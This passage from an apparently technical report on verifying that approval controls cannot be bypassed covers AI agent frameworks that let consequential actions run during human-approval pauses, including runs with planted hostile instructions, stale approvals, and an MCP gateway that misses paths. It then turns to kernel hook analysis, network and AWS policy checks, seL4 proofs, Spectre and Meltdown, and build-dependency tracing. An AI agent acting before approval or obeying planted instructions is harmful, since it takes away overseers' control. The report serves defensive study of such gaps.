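The probes show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would. To get closer to real use, Khan connected four AI models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times across three tasks. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%. Again, the pooled figure combines very different results: 133 of these runs were with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek.

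Some models often propose a consequential action together with a harmless lookup, while others work through their actions one at a time. In all 215 cases where a model proposed the two together, the consequential action took effect during the pause. Khan does not present this as a surprise, because it follows from the mechanism. The test workflow put the approval and the consequential action on separate branches, so the figure does not apply to a layout in which the approval comes first on the same branch.

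A quicker approver would not have prevented the action, because the framework completes the step before it returns control to anyone who could reject it. In separate runs without a model, Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action took effect in all 20 runs at each of the five lengths tested.

The 18% comes from three tasks that Khan chose, from ten he had written to provoke the behaviour, because they provoked it most. He says explicitly that it is not a rate for agents in general. Over all ten tasks, GPT-4o proposed the risky combination in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. He then looked at the same two models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations written by other researchers. None of the 71 batches that included a consequential action paired it with a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions together in nine of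 its 52 batches.

The task seems to matter at least as much as the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent consequential actions, such as deploying a program and notifying people about it, the model issued both at once in all 500 runs. About a third of the τ-bench tasks (60 of 165) need at least two consequential actions, though not necessarily independent ones. When the material the agent was reading contained a planted hostile instruction, the action took effect during the pause in 121 of 400 runs, ranging from 95 in 100 for GPT-4o to none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Khan concludes that the gap is mostly latent in everyday use, because models tend to take consequential actions one after another. That tendency is specific to particular models, so a firm that switches models may lose the protection without noticing.

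Khan also repeated the 1,200 runs with every action going through an external gate he designed, and no action took effect during the pause. This is good evidence that the gate holds the actions that reach it. Because the experiment sent every action to the gate, it provides no evidence about actions that bypass it. Ensuring that every action goes through the gate is a separate problem, and Khan ranks several methods of enforcing this.

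### Thirteen public reports

Khan searched the public pages where users report problems with the frameworks to see whether these failures had occurred outside the laboratory. He read each thread in full and counted only reports that showed a control failing. He found 13, on the pages of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Five were about several approvals pending in parallel, six about actions repeated after a pause, and two about runs that continued after cancellation.

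The reports support some of the laboratory findings better than others. Users described work restarting from the beginning and a cancelled program running to completion. But none of the five reports about parallel approvals mentions an action taking effect while somebody was deciding. They describe a related fault, in which the framework fails to keep several pending approvals apart, and one of LangGraph's maintainers has filed an issue about it. Khan therefore does not claim that the public record confirms the main finding, which rests on the probes and the live runs.

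He also treats 13 as a lower bound on the number of incidents and not as a rate, since the total number of runs is unknown. Most of the reports come from the framework with the largest public tracker. Incidents are also likely to be under-reported, because an operator who clicks "reject" may never learn that the action had already happened, or may blame the tool. The approver of the firm's first invoice would see a rejected payment on the screen and have no reason to look for a second one.

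The probes cover particular releases from mid-2026, and Khan compared successive releases only for LangGraph, so later updates may have closed some of the gaps. He could not test closed commercial platforms because outsiders cannot observe what runs inside them.

### Answers that do not reach the action

A gate can also fail when the workflow stops and waits. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, ran workflows in pairs, once with an approval and once with a rejection, keeping everything else the same. They took the workflows from a public archive for n8n, a tool for building automations by connecting steps on a diagram. They selected 100 workflows with an approval they could interpret, and 59 of these allowed a fair comparison. Four of the 59 carried out the protected effect despite the rejection, and the other 55 did not.

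Three of the four workflows sent a customer reply, queued a video and published a social media post without checking the person's answer. The fourth followed its branch for rejections, but that branch recorded the item as approved. All four had passed a source inspection that looked for a gate. A reviewer who checks only a diagram of the workflow would find complete mediation, because the path to the effect runs through the approval step, but the person's answer has no connection to the effect.

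Four of the 59 workflows failed, a rate of 6.8% (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%). Deng and colleagues do not offer this as an estimate for n8n workflows in general, because they selected workflows that were easy to interpret. The failures came from how people had wired the workflows. In a separate test with simulated shop orders, three AI models never carried out the forbidden action after receiving a rejection, across 300 cases.

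The team also found that transfers could go ahead on stale approvals. In simulated banking tests with a framework called Agno, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead in all four cases with each of the three models. In another set of cases, the person withdrew the approval and approved a different transfer, and the old one still went ahead four times out of four. There were few cases, but they reproduce the fault in the firm's second reading of the supplier file.

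Errors in the other direction, where approved actions were not carried out, were much more common. A later version of CrewAI than Khan tested, with approval attached to a step of the workflow, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause in certain kinds of workflow. It correctly held back all 672 rejected actions. Failing to send an approved payment is safe in a narrow sense, but this kind of failure can lead an engineer to write a retry worker.

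### Whether the test itself can fail

A control that blocked everything would get a perfect score on any test that counted only unapproved effects. Deng and colleagues included such a control for comparison, and it stopped all 100 forbidden actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. *WebAgents* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on the web, also checks for overblocking, using a larger test suite of 716 deliberate violations and 295 harmless cases that follow the same routes.

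The campaign also includes a check that the tests can detect a missing gate. The complete system blocked all 80 violations that its runtime mediation was meant to stop. With that component removed, it blocked 24. Without such a comparison, a clean result could mean only that the tests never attempted anything the gate had to block. The firm could run the same check by switching off the approval step in a test copy of its workflow and seeing whether the tests fail, as they should if they test the approval.

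A large number of test cases can be weaker evidence than it appears if many of the cases are similar. The 716 violations in *WebAgents* come from 61 templates. For a system that stopped all 716, the $3/n$ bound would be 0.4% if the cases were independent, but about 5% if variants of the same template always had the same outcome. For the same reason, Khan's 1,000 random workflows are better evidence about LangGraph's rule for pausing than about 1,000 different situations.

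A failure needs no such calculation, because anyone can repeat the probe on the same version and see another action run during an approval. What a pass shows depends on whether the inventory behind the tests is complete. Wang (2026) tested this dependence with real queued changes in *Matoi*, a study of when a system may reuse an earlier analysis of an agent's action, and found that a claim of coverage fails if the inventory is wrongly treated as complete. The firm could adapt Khan's probe and learn in an afternoon whether its second payment waits for approval. It could also copy all eight of Li and colleagues' classes and still miss the retry worker, because no one has listed it.

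## Checking every path with program analysis and proof

A test shows what happened on the path it ran. Program analysis examines source code or configuration without running it, and can reach conclusions about every path at once. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes this contrast in describing Cedar, its language for access rules. Most development teams test specific cases, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, which catches only obvious problems. An analysis can check whether anybody outside a given list can view it.

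However, the analysis covers only the paths in a model, a simplified description of the system that a person has written or a tool has extracted. It can miss a path that the model omits, just as testing can miss a path outside its sample.

### The payment workflow as a graph

A small model of the payment workflow needs only a point for each component and an arrow wherever one component can pass a payment to another. For payments above €10,000, the firm's written description gives this graph:

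agent → approver → payment service → bank

An analyst can check the non-bypass claim by deleting the approver from the graph and looking for any remaining route from the agent to the bank. No route remains, which proves the claim for this graph. The search is fast because it visits each point and arrow once, however many routes they form. For example, a workflow of 20 stages with two interchangeable components at each stage has more than a million routes but only 40 components.

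Now suppose the firm discovers the retry worker and adds it:

payment service → retry queue → retry worker → bank

With the approver deleted, the agent still cannot reach the bank, because in this graph the queue receives payments only from the payment service, and the payment service receives them only from the approver. The check passes even though the worker is now in the model. It passes because the graph has only one starting point, the agent. An engineer with access to the queue could also put a payment there, and so could a faulty program. Once the firm adds these, the search finds a route:

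other writers → retry queue → retry worker → bank

The firm therefore has to list everything that can start a payment as well as everything that can pass one on.

### Permission checks in the Linux kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has the same problem on a far larger scale. The Linux Security Modules framework consists of hooks, which are places in the kernel's source code where the kernel checks an operation against a security policy before allowing it. Developers placed the hooks by hand throughout the code, so there is no single place to inspect. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) presented tools that check the hooks while the kernel runs. The tools found some errors, but only in code that the test programs used.

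The same three researchers also tried analysing the source code. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, used a tool that attaches labels to the variables in a program. Their check works like this:

1. List the kinds of object that need protection, such as files and network sockets, and label each variable that holds one "unchecked" where it first appears.
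2. Find every function that reads or changes such an object, and make it accept only objects labelled "checked".
3. Let nothing except a hook change the label from "unchecked" to "checked".
4. In each function that contains a hook, confirm that the hook comes before any use of the object, that the code cannot skip it, and that the variable does not receive a different object afterwards.
5. Follow each object through every chain of function calls, and report an error wherever an unchecked object reaches a function that accepts only checked ones.

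The firm could do the same by labelling every new payment "unapproved", letting only the approval step change the label, and making the bank connection accept only approved payments. The retry worker's code would then produce an error if the firm included it in the analysis.

The tool reported 524 errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, including 431 in networking. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialise an object or update the count of programs using it, changes that need no permission. After Zhang and colleagues identified these functions by hand and excluded them, 126 errors remained. Only a couple of the errors they found were exploitable.

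One of these closely resembles the payment service's second reading of the supplier file. The kernel looked up a file by its number and checked the permission, then looked up the number again and locked whatever file it found. If the number referred to a different file by then, the kernel locked a file it had not checked. Ordinary test programs would probably never reveal this, because they do not change which file the number refers to between the two lookups. The researchers posted a correction, and later versions of Linux included it.

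Another error resembles a stale approval, because a program that had mapped a file into its memory could keep reading it after the file's security settings had changed. The Linux developers regarded a check on every read as optional and documented the exception. Other errors came from operations the kernel starts itself, such as saving a program's memory after a crash. The kernel checked permission when it created the file but not for each later write, although it would check every write by a user's program. The retry worker also acts without a request from anyone, so it misses a check designed around requests.

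The analysis had known gaps. It ignored global variables, which held fewer than 2% of the protected objects. In certain assignments, the tool also assumed that an object had been checked when it had not, which could hide a real error. To verify that the *right* hook preceded an operation, and not just any hook, the researchers needed a list of the hooks each operation required. They took the list from their runtime tools, so this part of the analysis depended on what had happened in test runs.

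### How the model of function calls changes the result

*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that examines three kinds of permission check across the whole Linux kernel, which by then had nearly 16 million lines of code. The tool has to infer which functions need protection, because no document lists them. If a permission check always comes before a particular call to a function, the tool treats the function as privileged and looks for other paths that reach it without the check. This finds inconsistencies well, but it would miss a function that nobody ever protected.

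To find the paths, PeX needs a graph of which functions call which others. Building one is difficult because the kernel often makes indirect calls, where the line of code does not name the function it will run. A line that writes to a file, for example, runs different code for each type of storage. The PeX team compared three ways of working out the possible targets, using Linux in its default configuration:

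| Method | Indirect calls resolved | Targets per resolved call | Groups of warnings | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match calls to the kernel's own interfaces (PeX) | 86% | 3.6 | 1,135 | 21 |
| Match any function of the same type | 100% | about 10,000 | 1,885 | 21 |
| Trace data separately for each system call | 1% | 3.6 | 491 | 6 |

(A system call is a request from a program to the kernel.)

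Matching by type adds many arrows that do not correspond to real calls, and each can produce a false alarm. The last method leaves out almost all the arrows for indirect calls, so it misses most of the bugs. It also produces the fewest warnings, so someone who saw only its output might think the kernel had fewer bugs than it does. An analysis is called sound if its model includes every real path, even if it also includes some imaginary ones. Only a sound analysis can support a non-bypass claim, because a path missing from the model produces no warning.

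The bug counts favour PeX because they cover only the 36 bugs that PeX reported in the full kernel. The table gives the number of those bugs that each method could also find, and excludes any bug that PeX missed. PeX resolved 92% of the 115,537 indirect calls in the full kernel, leaving about 9,000 unresolved.

PeX produced 2,088 groups of warnings for the full kernel. The researchers reviewed them by hand and reported 36 bugs, of which the kernel's developers confirmed 14. Twelve of those were missing or inconsistent checks, and two were unnecessary duplicates. The researchers reported conservatively and suspected that they had overlooked real bugs among the other warnings because they did not know the code as well as its developers did. Security checks in general are often missing. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (2019)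 found 278 new cases in the Linux kernel, and the kernel's maintainers accepted 151 of the corrections.

Experts sometimes disagreed about whether a known path was missing a check. PeX found a path that read a file-system link without the usual security hook, though it did require administrator rights. Some developers thought that requirement was enough. Others wanted the hook as well, and the PeX team agreed with them because the hooks are meant to limit even a compromised program running with administrator rights. The firm would face a similar dispute if someone argued that the retry worker needs no approval step because only trusted engineers can edit its queue.

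PeX began its search for missing checks at the system calls. It left out background threads and the code that responds to hardware signals, because a user's program cannot call these directly. That is sensible for a study of what users can do, but it misses the kind of self-starting operation that caused some of the errors in 2002. The payment graph had the same gap when the agent was its only starting point.

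### Networks and access policies

Reachability analysis does not need source code. In a network, a packet of data carries a header, a string of bits that includes its source and destination. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, treat each router or firewall as a function that takes a set of headers and returns the set that it lets through, possibly after rewriting some bits. They start with every possible header and apply the functions in order along each path from $a$ to $b$:

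$$R_{a \to b} = \bigcup_{\text{paths } a \to b} T_n(\Gamma(T_{n-1}(\cdots \Gamma(T_1(h,p)) \cdots)))$$

Here $h$ is the set of headers that enter at port $p$, $T_i$ is the function for the $i$-th device on the path, and $\Gamma$ carries the headers along the cable to the next device. If the result is empty, no packet from $a$ can reach $b$.

Suppose headers have only four bits, and write x for a bit that can be 0 or 1, so that xxxx covers all 16 headers. If the first router forwards only 1xxx and the next firewall forwards only x0xx, then 10xx remains, a single pattern that covers four headers. If a last firewall accepts only 11xx, nothing remains, and the analysis has ruled out all 16 headers without sending any of them. Real headers are much longer, but a check between two parts of Stanford University's backbone network took 13 seconds.

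Verifying a control requires a slightly different check, which tests whether traffic can reach its destination only through a required point. Kazemian, Chang and colleagues included this kind of check, called reachability via a waypoint, in *Real Time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* (2013). They also pointed out that a network can change faster than earlier tools could collect and analyse its state, so a proof may be out of date by the time it is finished.

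The firm could use such an analysis to check whether any machine other than the payment server can connect to the bank. If the retry worker ran on a different machine, the analysis would find it even if nobody knew it existed, because the analysis covers addresses rather than a list of known programs. If the worker ran on the payment server, its packets could have the same headers as legitimate ones, and the check would pass. Kazemian and colleagues assume that a packet's contents do not affect how the network handles it, so their model cannot distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one.

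Access policies, the rules that specify who may do what to which resource, are closer to the question of approval. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates each policy into a logical formula. A program called a solver then looks for values that make the formula true, or proves that there are none. If the firm wrote its payment permissions as such a policy, it could ask the solver about

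$$\text{Allowed}(p, a) \;\land\; a = \text{send payment} \;\land\; p \neq \text{payment service}$$

where $p$ is the program making the request and $a$ is the action. If no values satisfy the formula, the policy lets only the payment service send payments. If some do, the solver returns an example, such as $p$ = retry worker. AWS also offers a tool, which *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes, that summarises a policy as a short set of statements about who has access. This can reveal a holder of access whom nobody thought to ask about. But if an engineer copied the bank credential into the worker's settings, the policy has no record of it and the summary will not either.

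A single policy may not determine whether a request is allowed, because several policies can apply to it. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store of photos in one customer account and a role called Ace in another. The store's policy grants access to Ace's account without naming Ace, and Ace's own policy allows Ace to read the store. AWS allows the request, because the administrator of Ace's account can pass on access that the account has received. But the store's policy appears to refuse Ace when read alone, so an analyst who checked each policy separately and required both to allow the request would miss this working path.

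Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled the whole engine that combines the policies, closely enough to match its code line by line. They then tested the model against both the engine and its documentation, and the unusual cases they found led AWS to change the documentation. So even this proof relies on tests to establish that the model behaves like the engine. The testing is worthwhile because one model serves many policies.

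The solver also checks only the property that someone has defined. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. A policy just below the threshold would not meet that condition, even if its owner thought that too many addresses had access.

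### What a proved kernel guarantees

These analyses check whether a request reaches the control, and most assume that the control itself works. Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ask in *TALISMAN* whether reference monitor implementations have flaws of their own. The most thorough answer for an operating system is seL4, a very small kernel that mainly keeps programs apart and lets them communicate only through channels they have permission to use.

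In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4's C code, about 8,700 lines, does only what its formal specification allows. A computer checked every step. The proof rules out classes of fault, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, for every possible input. Later proofs showed that a program cannot change data without permission, and extended the result from the C code to the machine code that runs on certain processors. seL4 comes close to Anderson's requirement for a control small enough to analyse completely, but the original project took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods.

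The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the start-up code were correct, and that the hardware behaved as its model described. It also assumed that devices that can write directly to memory were trustworthy or restricted. Later work removed some of these assumptions, notably the one about the compiler, but a proof about software always needs some assumptions about the machine that runs it.

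If the firm ran its workflow on seL4, it could be very confident that a program without permission to contact the bank could not do so through the kernel. The firm would still have to decide which programs get that permission. If an engineer gave it to the retry worker, seL4 would correctly allow the worker to contact the bank. The kernel's specification doesn't cover approvals, so the firm would need to prove separately that its own programs and permissions send every large payment through the approver.

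### Spectre and Meltdown

The assumption about hardware became a practical problem in January 2018, when researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a modern processor starts running instructions before it has determined whether they should run. If they should not, it discards the results, and the program behaves as if the instructions never ran. But the instructions leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and another program can detect those traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond.

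Meltdown let a program use data from the kernel's memory for an instant before the processor enforced the rule against reading it. Spectre let an attacker make another program briefly follow a path that its own logic excluded, for example past a check that should have stopped it. A source-code analysis like the ones for Linux would have found nothing wrong, because the check does come before the use in the code and the path around it existed only in the processor.

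The seL4 proofs remained valid, but their model of the machine included neither these discarded instructions nor the time that memory takes to respond. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential had explicitly excluded leaks through timing. Spectre and Meltdown reveal data but do not change it, so an attacker could not use them to send a payment directly. The attacker could instead use them to learn one of the firm's bank credentials, then use that credential to send a payment, bypassing the approver.

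### From 123 paths to 59

A model can also be wrong about the software itself. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway for AI agents that runs inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for agents to call tools such as file readers and web browsers. Developers usually put the safety check in a library that the agent's own program loads, so that program can skip or alter the check. Son puts the check in the kernel, where the agent's program cannot reach it, and runs the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with a fixed list of ways to make requests.

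In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Son reported a test program that listed 123 paths from agent to system and found that the gateway's counter rose exactly once for each. The paper claimed complete mediation and supported the claim with an argument from the structure of the code. The function that makes a tool call without a check is private to the kernel, and code in the sandbox can reach it only through another function that performs the check.

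Son rebuilt the test program and ran it in July 2026. It listed 59 paths, and not all of them were mediated. In the revised paper Son withdrew the earlier claim and published this breakdown:

| Type of path | Paths | Mediated | No verdict needed | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
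| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths in the third column need no verdict because they only read descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The six in the last column do reach protected resources, and the gateway does not check them.

The system's coverage depends on which paths are counted. The gateway mediates 43 of all 59 paths, or 73%. Excluding the ten paths that need no verdict, it mediates 43 of 49, or 88%. Those 49 include 35 paths for sandbox functions and tools, all of which it mediates, and 14 for system calls, of which it mediates only eight, or 57%. If Son had added 100 harmless tools and sent them all through the gateway, the 88% figure would have risen to 96% with the same six paths still ungated. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number and type of ungated paths before looking at any percentage.

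The ten exclusions also rest on a judgement that reading a list of tools does no damage, which is true in most systems. If the list were confidential, reading it would be a protected effect and those paths would belong in the denominator. The counts of 123 and 59 come from different test programs, so the drop does not mean that Son closed 64 paths. The count of 123 supported a stronger claim that turned out to be wrong.

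Son now limits the claim of complete mediation to the sandbox functions and the tools, and lists what the argument does not prove. The argument assumes that the compiler enforcing the sandbox is correct, although such compilers have had faults that broke the isolation. It covers only synchronous paths, where the agent makes a request and waits for the answer. Spectre-type leaks are less likely because Anima OS does not share the machine among customers, but Son says they are "not formally precluded". The threat model also leaves out a fault in the payment workflow. If several agents run at once, the file a request refers to may change after the gateway has examined the request and before the tool opens the file.

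The gateway can also make wrong decisions about the calls it checks. In a test with 101 tool calls, it let through seven of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones. The gateway checked all 101 calls, so a perfect coverage score would not have ruled out these errors.

### What AI changes

Most of these checks have been expensive because they need expert labour, but AI systems can now do much of that work. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones in widely used software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. These were mostly ordinary programming errors rather than missing approvals, but a system that can trace data through unfamiliar code can also help with warnings like the 2,088 groups from PeX, by looking up what each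 function does and explaining why a path seems harmless. If it wrongly dismisses a warning, a real bypass disappears from the list, so somebody should check a sample of the dismissals.

Proof is better suited to AI because a proof checker verifies each step and rejects an invalid proof, whoever wrote it. If AI writes most of the steps, a proof like seL4's could take far less than 20 person-years, and a firm might afford to prove properties of its own payment code and repeat the proof after every release. People would still have to examine the statement being proved and the model it refers to.

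AI can also help search for items missing from the inventory, but the search does not prove that the inventory is complete. The firm could give an AI system its source code, server settings, scheduled jobs and bank records, and ask it to find everything that contacts the bank or holds a credential for it. If the system reports a retry worker, an engineer can quickly confirm that it exists and add it to the graph. If the system reports nothing, the result covers only the material the firm provided, and someone who forgot the worker may well have left out the server it runs on.

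## Finding undeclared dependencies by tracing and isolation

Tests, proofs and formulas all rely on somebody having listed every relevant path or dependency. One way to look for gaps is to compare what a workflow declares with what it uses. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for build systems, which turn source code into finished programs. Developers declare what each part of a build depends on, and a computer can record every file the build opens.

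### One missing line in a build file

A large program can take hours to build from scratch, so developers use tools such as Make to run incremental builds, which repeat only the steps whose inputs have changed. Developers list the dependencies of each output in a build file, which Make uses to determine which steps to repeat.

*An empirical study of unspecified dependencies in make-based build systems* (Bezemer, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a source file, app.c, uses app.h, which uses header.h. The build file lists app.c and app.h as dependencies of the output, app.o, but omits header.h.

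Suppose header.h sets the limit above which a payment needs approval. A developer lowers the limit from €10,000 to €5,000 and runs Make. Make checks the two listed files, finds that neither has changed, and reports that app.o is up to date. The program runs normally with no error message, but payments of €7,000 still go out without approval. A full build would have used the new limit, so a team that tests only full builds would not notice the fault.

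In this example header.h is a missing dependency, meaning that the build uses it but the build file does not declare it. A redundant dependency is the opposite: the build file declares it but the build does not use it. If $A(t)$ is the set of files that the build actually uses to make output $t$, and $D(t)$ is the set that the build file declares, directly or indirectly, then

$$\text{Missing}(t) = A(t) \setminus D(t), \qquad \text{Redundant}(t) = D(t) \setminus A(t)$$

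A redundant dependency wastes time, but a missing one can produce a wrong result. The error can be intermittent because Make also uses the declared dependencies to decide which steps can run in parallel. In the Linux kernel, the file uImage was made from zImage, but the build file did not declare this dependency. When the two steps ran in parallel, uImage was sometimes invalid, depending on which step finished first.

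### How common missing dependencies are

Bezemer and colleagues recorded which files were read and written during full builds of four established open-source projects: GLib, OpenLDAP, Linux and Qt. They compared these records with the build files and found 1,230,264 undeclared dependencies. In Linux, 51% of all dependencies were undeclared. They then worked out the reason for each one, grouping those with a common cause:

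| Reason | Undeclared dependencies |
|---|---|
| Helper files that the build creates for its own later use | 594,303 |
| Widely used files that developers left out on purpose | 394,552 |
| Temporary files | 235,862 |
| Libraries that developers promise to keep compatible | 5,511 |
| Errors in the build file | 36 |

Most of these do no harm. The second row, for example, comes from Linux, where almost every source file uses autoconf.h, a file of configuration settings. If the build file declared this dependency everywhere, changing one setting would rebuild nearly the whole kernel. The developers therefore left it undeclared and gave each setting its own small file, so changing a setting rebuilds only the parts that use it.

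The 36 errors, about one in 34,000, were all in GLib. A GLib developer agreed that the proposed corrections were right but saw little point in them, because the errors would matter only in situations that don't occur in practice. The developer may well be right, but a build record can't confirm a prediction about what people will do with the code.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues presented Buildfs, a tool for finding such errors, at the SPLASH programming conference in 2020. They had used it to examine 612 projects. Developers of 47 projects confirmed and fixed 247 of the issues it found.

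Licker and Rice (2019), in *Detecting Incorrect Build Rules*, tested whether missing dependencies led to wrong results. Their method, which they call build fuzzing, does not require reading the build file:

1. Record a full build to learn which outputs depend on which inputs.
2. Change one input and run an incremental build.
3. Check that every output that depends on this input has been rebuilt, and that no others have.
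4. Repeat for each of the other inputs.

They started with about 500 candidate projects, tested those that met their criteria, and found missing or redundant dependencies in 30, including Linux and the MySQL database. They managed to fix ten. For 87 of the 545 files they tested in Redis, another database, changing the file led to an incorrect incremental build.

*Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents EChecker, a tool that avoids running a slow full build for every check. It records one full build, then updates the record after each change to the code. For the Python project, a typical check took 16 seconds, compared with 315 for Buildfs. Across 20 consecutive versions of each of 12 projects, EChecker reported 1,635 missing and 663 redundant dependencies, of which 32 were false alarms. More than half of the missing dependencies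 (915) were in Python, and three projects had none.

One of those three was Redis. The two studies used different versions of Redis and different definitions of an error, so it is hard to tell whether Redis had improved. Licker and Rice attributed some of its problems to how it handles libraries included from other projects, and one tool might count such problems while another ignores them. A count of zero therefore means little unless one knows which problems the tool counts.

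### What a trace leaves out

Tracing records what a program uses as it runs. If a trace is more reliable than a declaration, developers could stop writing declarations. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) introduces Rattle, a build system that works this way. Developers list only the commands, in an order that works. Rattle records the files that each command reads and writes, and skips the command next time if none of them have changed.

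Spall and colleagues compared Rattle with Make on a series of versions of Vim, a text editor. In one version, a developer had changed a file that every compiled part of Vim used indirectly. The build file did not list it, so Make rebuilt none of those parts, while Rattle rebuilt them all. The omission seems to have done no harm that time, which they attribute to luck.

The paper's argument that Rattle's builds are correct assumes that the trace is complete. On Linux, the tracer replaces the standard library through which most programs open files, so it misses programs that call the kernel directly. On Macs, security rules prevent it from tracing programs that come with the operating system, including the usual compiler. These gaps caused few problems in the projects tested. Leaving Rattle on all the time made builds about 7% slower on Linux and 46% slower on Windows.

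Even a perfect tracer records only what happens in a particular run. Bezemer and colleagues traced the default configuration of each project, but Linux has hundreds of switches that include or exclude features, which create far too many configurations to trace them all. Lyu and colleagues report that EChecker overlooked no errors, but they compared its results with errors they found by tracing the same default configuration. A dependency that appears only in another configuration would be missing from both sets of results.

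The payment workflow has similar gaps. If the firm traces the payment service for a day, it will probably discover the second reading of the supplier file, which happens on every payment. It will miss a file that the service opens only for refunds if there are no refunds that day. It will also miss the retry worker's credential, because the worker is a separate program that the tracer isn't attached to. Analysing the source code would cover the refunds, but Bezemer and colleagues point out that it can miss files that are determined only while a program runs, so it is worth using both methods.

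Some dependencies do not involve opening a file. *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (Coetzee, Bhaskar and Necula, 2012) lists several that build tools usually ignore, including the time, remote databases, the tools' own settings and files that do not exist. A missing file matters because a compiler often searches several folders in order and uses the first file with the right name. If somebody later puts a file with that name in an earlier folder, the result changes even though every file the compiler originally read is the same.

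An approval can also depend on the absence of something. Someone may have approved a payment partly because there was no fraud warning about the supplier. If a warning appears an hour later, the approval is stale, although nothing the approver saw on screen has changed. To detect this, a trace must include the search that found no warning. Licker and Rice's tracer recorded only successful searches.

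They also assumed that anything a build downloads stays the same afterwards. Rattle effectively makes the same assumption. A download command reads no local files whose contents matter, so Rattle runs it once and then always skips it. This is safe for the file Spall and colleagues used it for, which never changes after publication, but it would not be safe for a supplier's bank account number, which can change.

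### Withholding everything undeclared

Isolation means running a step in an environment that contains only what it has declared, rather than recording what it uses. Lyu and colleagues explain that Bazel, a build tool developed by Google, does this by blocking access to undeclared files. In the three-file example, the compiler would fail to find header.h and the build would stop until somebody added the missing line.

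| Situation | Tracing | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| A step uses something undeclared | The record includes it | The step fails |
| The branch that uses it has not run | No sign of it | No sign until the branch runs, then a failure |
| The step gets it through a channel that the method does not cover | No sign of it | The step succeeds as usual |
| A declared dependency is never used | The comparison reveals it | No sign of it |

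The second row depends on when the firm uses isolation. If it isolates the payment service only during tests, it has the same problem as with tracing, because a refund branch that never runs in the tests cannot fail. If the isolation stays on in normal operation, the first real refund fails and somebody has to find out why. Permanent isolation therefore stops an omission from going unnoticed for years, although it doesn't find every omission in advance. Some payments will occasionally be late as a result, but that is usually better than sending money to the wrong account.

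The third row is more serious, because the step's success can give false confidence. If the isolation blocks files but leaves the network open, a program can download the supplier's details and carry on. Bezemer and colleagues quote Bazel's 2015 documentation, which warned that its checks for missing dependencies could not be complete in all cases. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide to using Bazel, similarly notes that the list of declared inputs does not prove that a tool never consulted something else on the machine. It recommends marking the record as incomplete for any kind of dependency that can't be observed reliably.

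Suppose the firm runs the payment service with access only to the approved payment and the bank. The service fails on the first payment because it can't open the supplier file, so the firm learns of the second reading within a minute. The retry worker keeps running because it is outside the isolated environment. To expose it, the firm would have to withhold something the worker needs wherever it runs. For example, the bank could cancel every existing credential and issue a new one only to the payment service. The bank would then refuse the worker's request the next time a payment timed out.

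### What software inventories cover

Tracing a program reveals its dependencies but not the systems that depend on it. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described "undeclared consumers", systems that use a machine-learning model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. The team may then break these systems by improving the model.

The department that maintains the supplier file could make the same mistake. Its clerks might save unverified account numbers in the file overnight, not knowing that the payment service reads them just before paying. The department could discover this dependency by logging every program that reads the file. The log can include programs that nobody thought to trace, as long as they reach the file through the system that keeps the log.

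Buyers usually can't trace how another company built its software, so they have to rely on a written inventory. The most common kind is a software bill of materials, or SBOM, which lists a program's components and the components inside those. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what the US cybersecurity agency and its international partners expect an SBOM to contain.

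FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* explains that, in a change from the 2021 version, an SBOM should now include every component, however indirect, and producers may no longer stop at a minimum depth. Indirect components matter, as the xz backdoor showed in 2024 when it reached a login program through a library that the program did not itself call for. When a vulnerability in a component becomes public, a customer who does not find that component in the SBOM will conclude that the product is safe, which is justified only if the list is complete.

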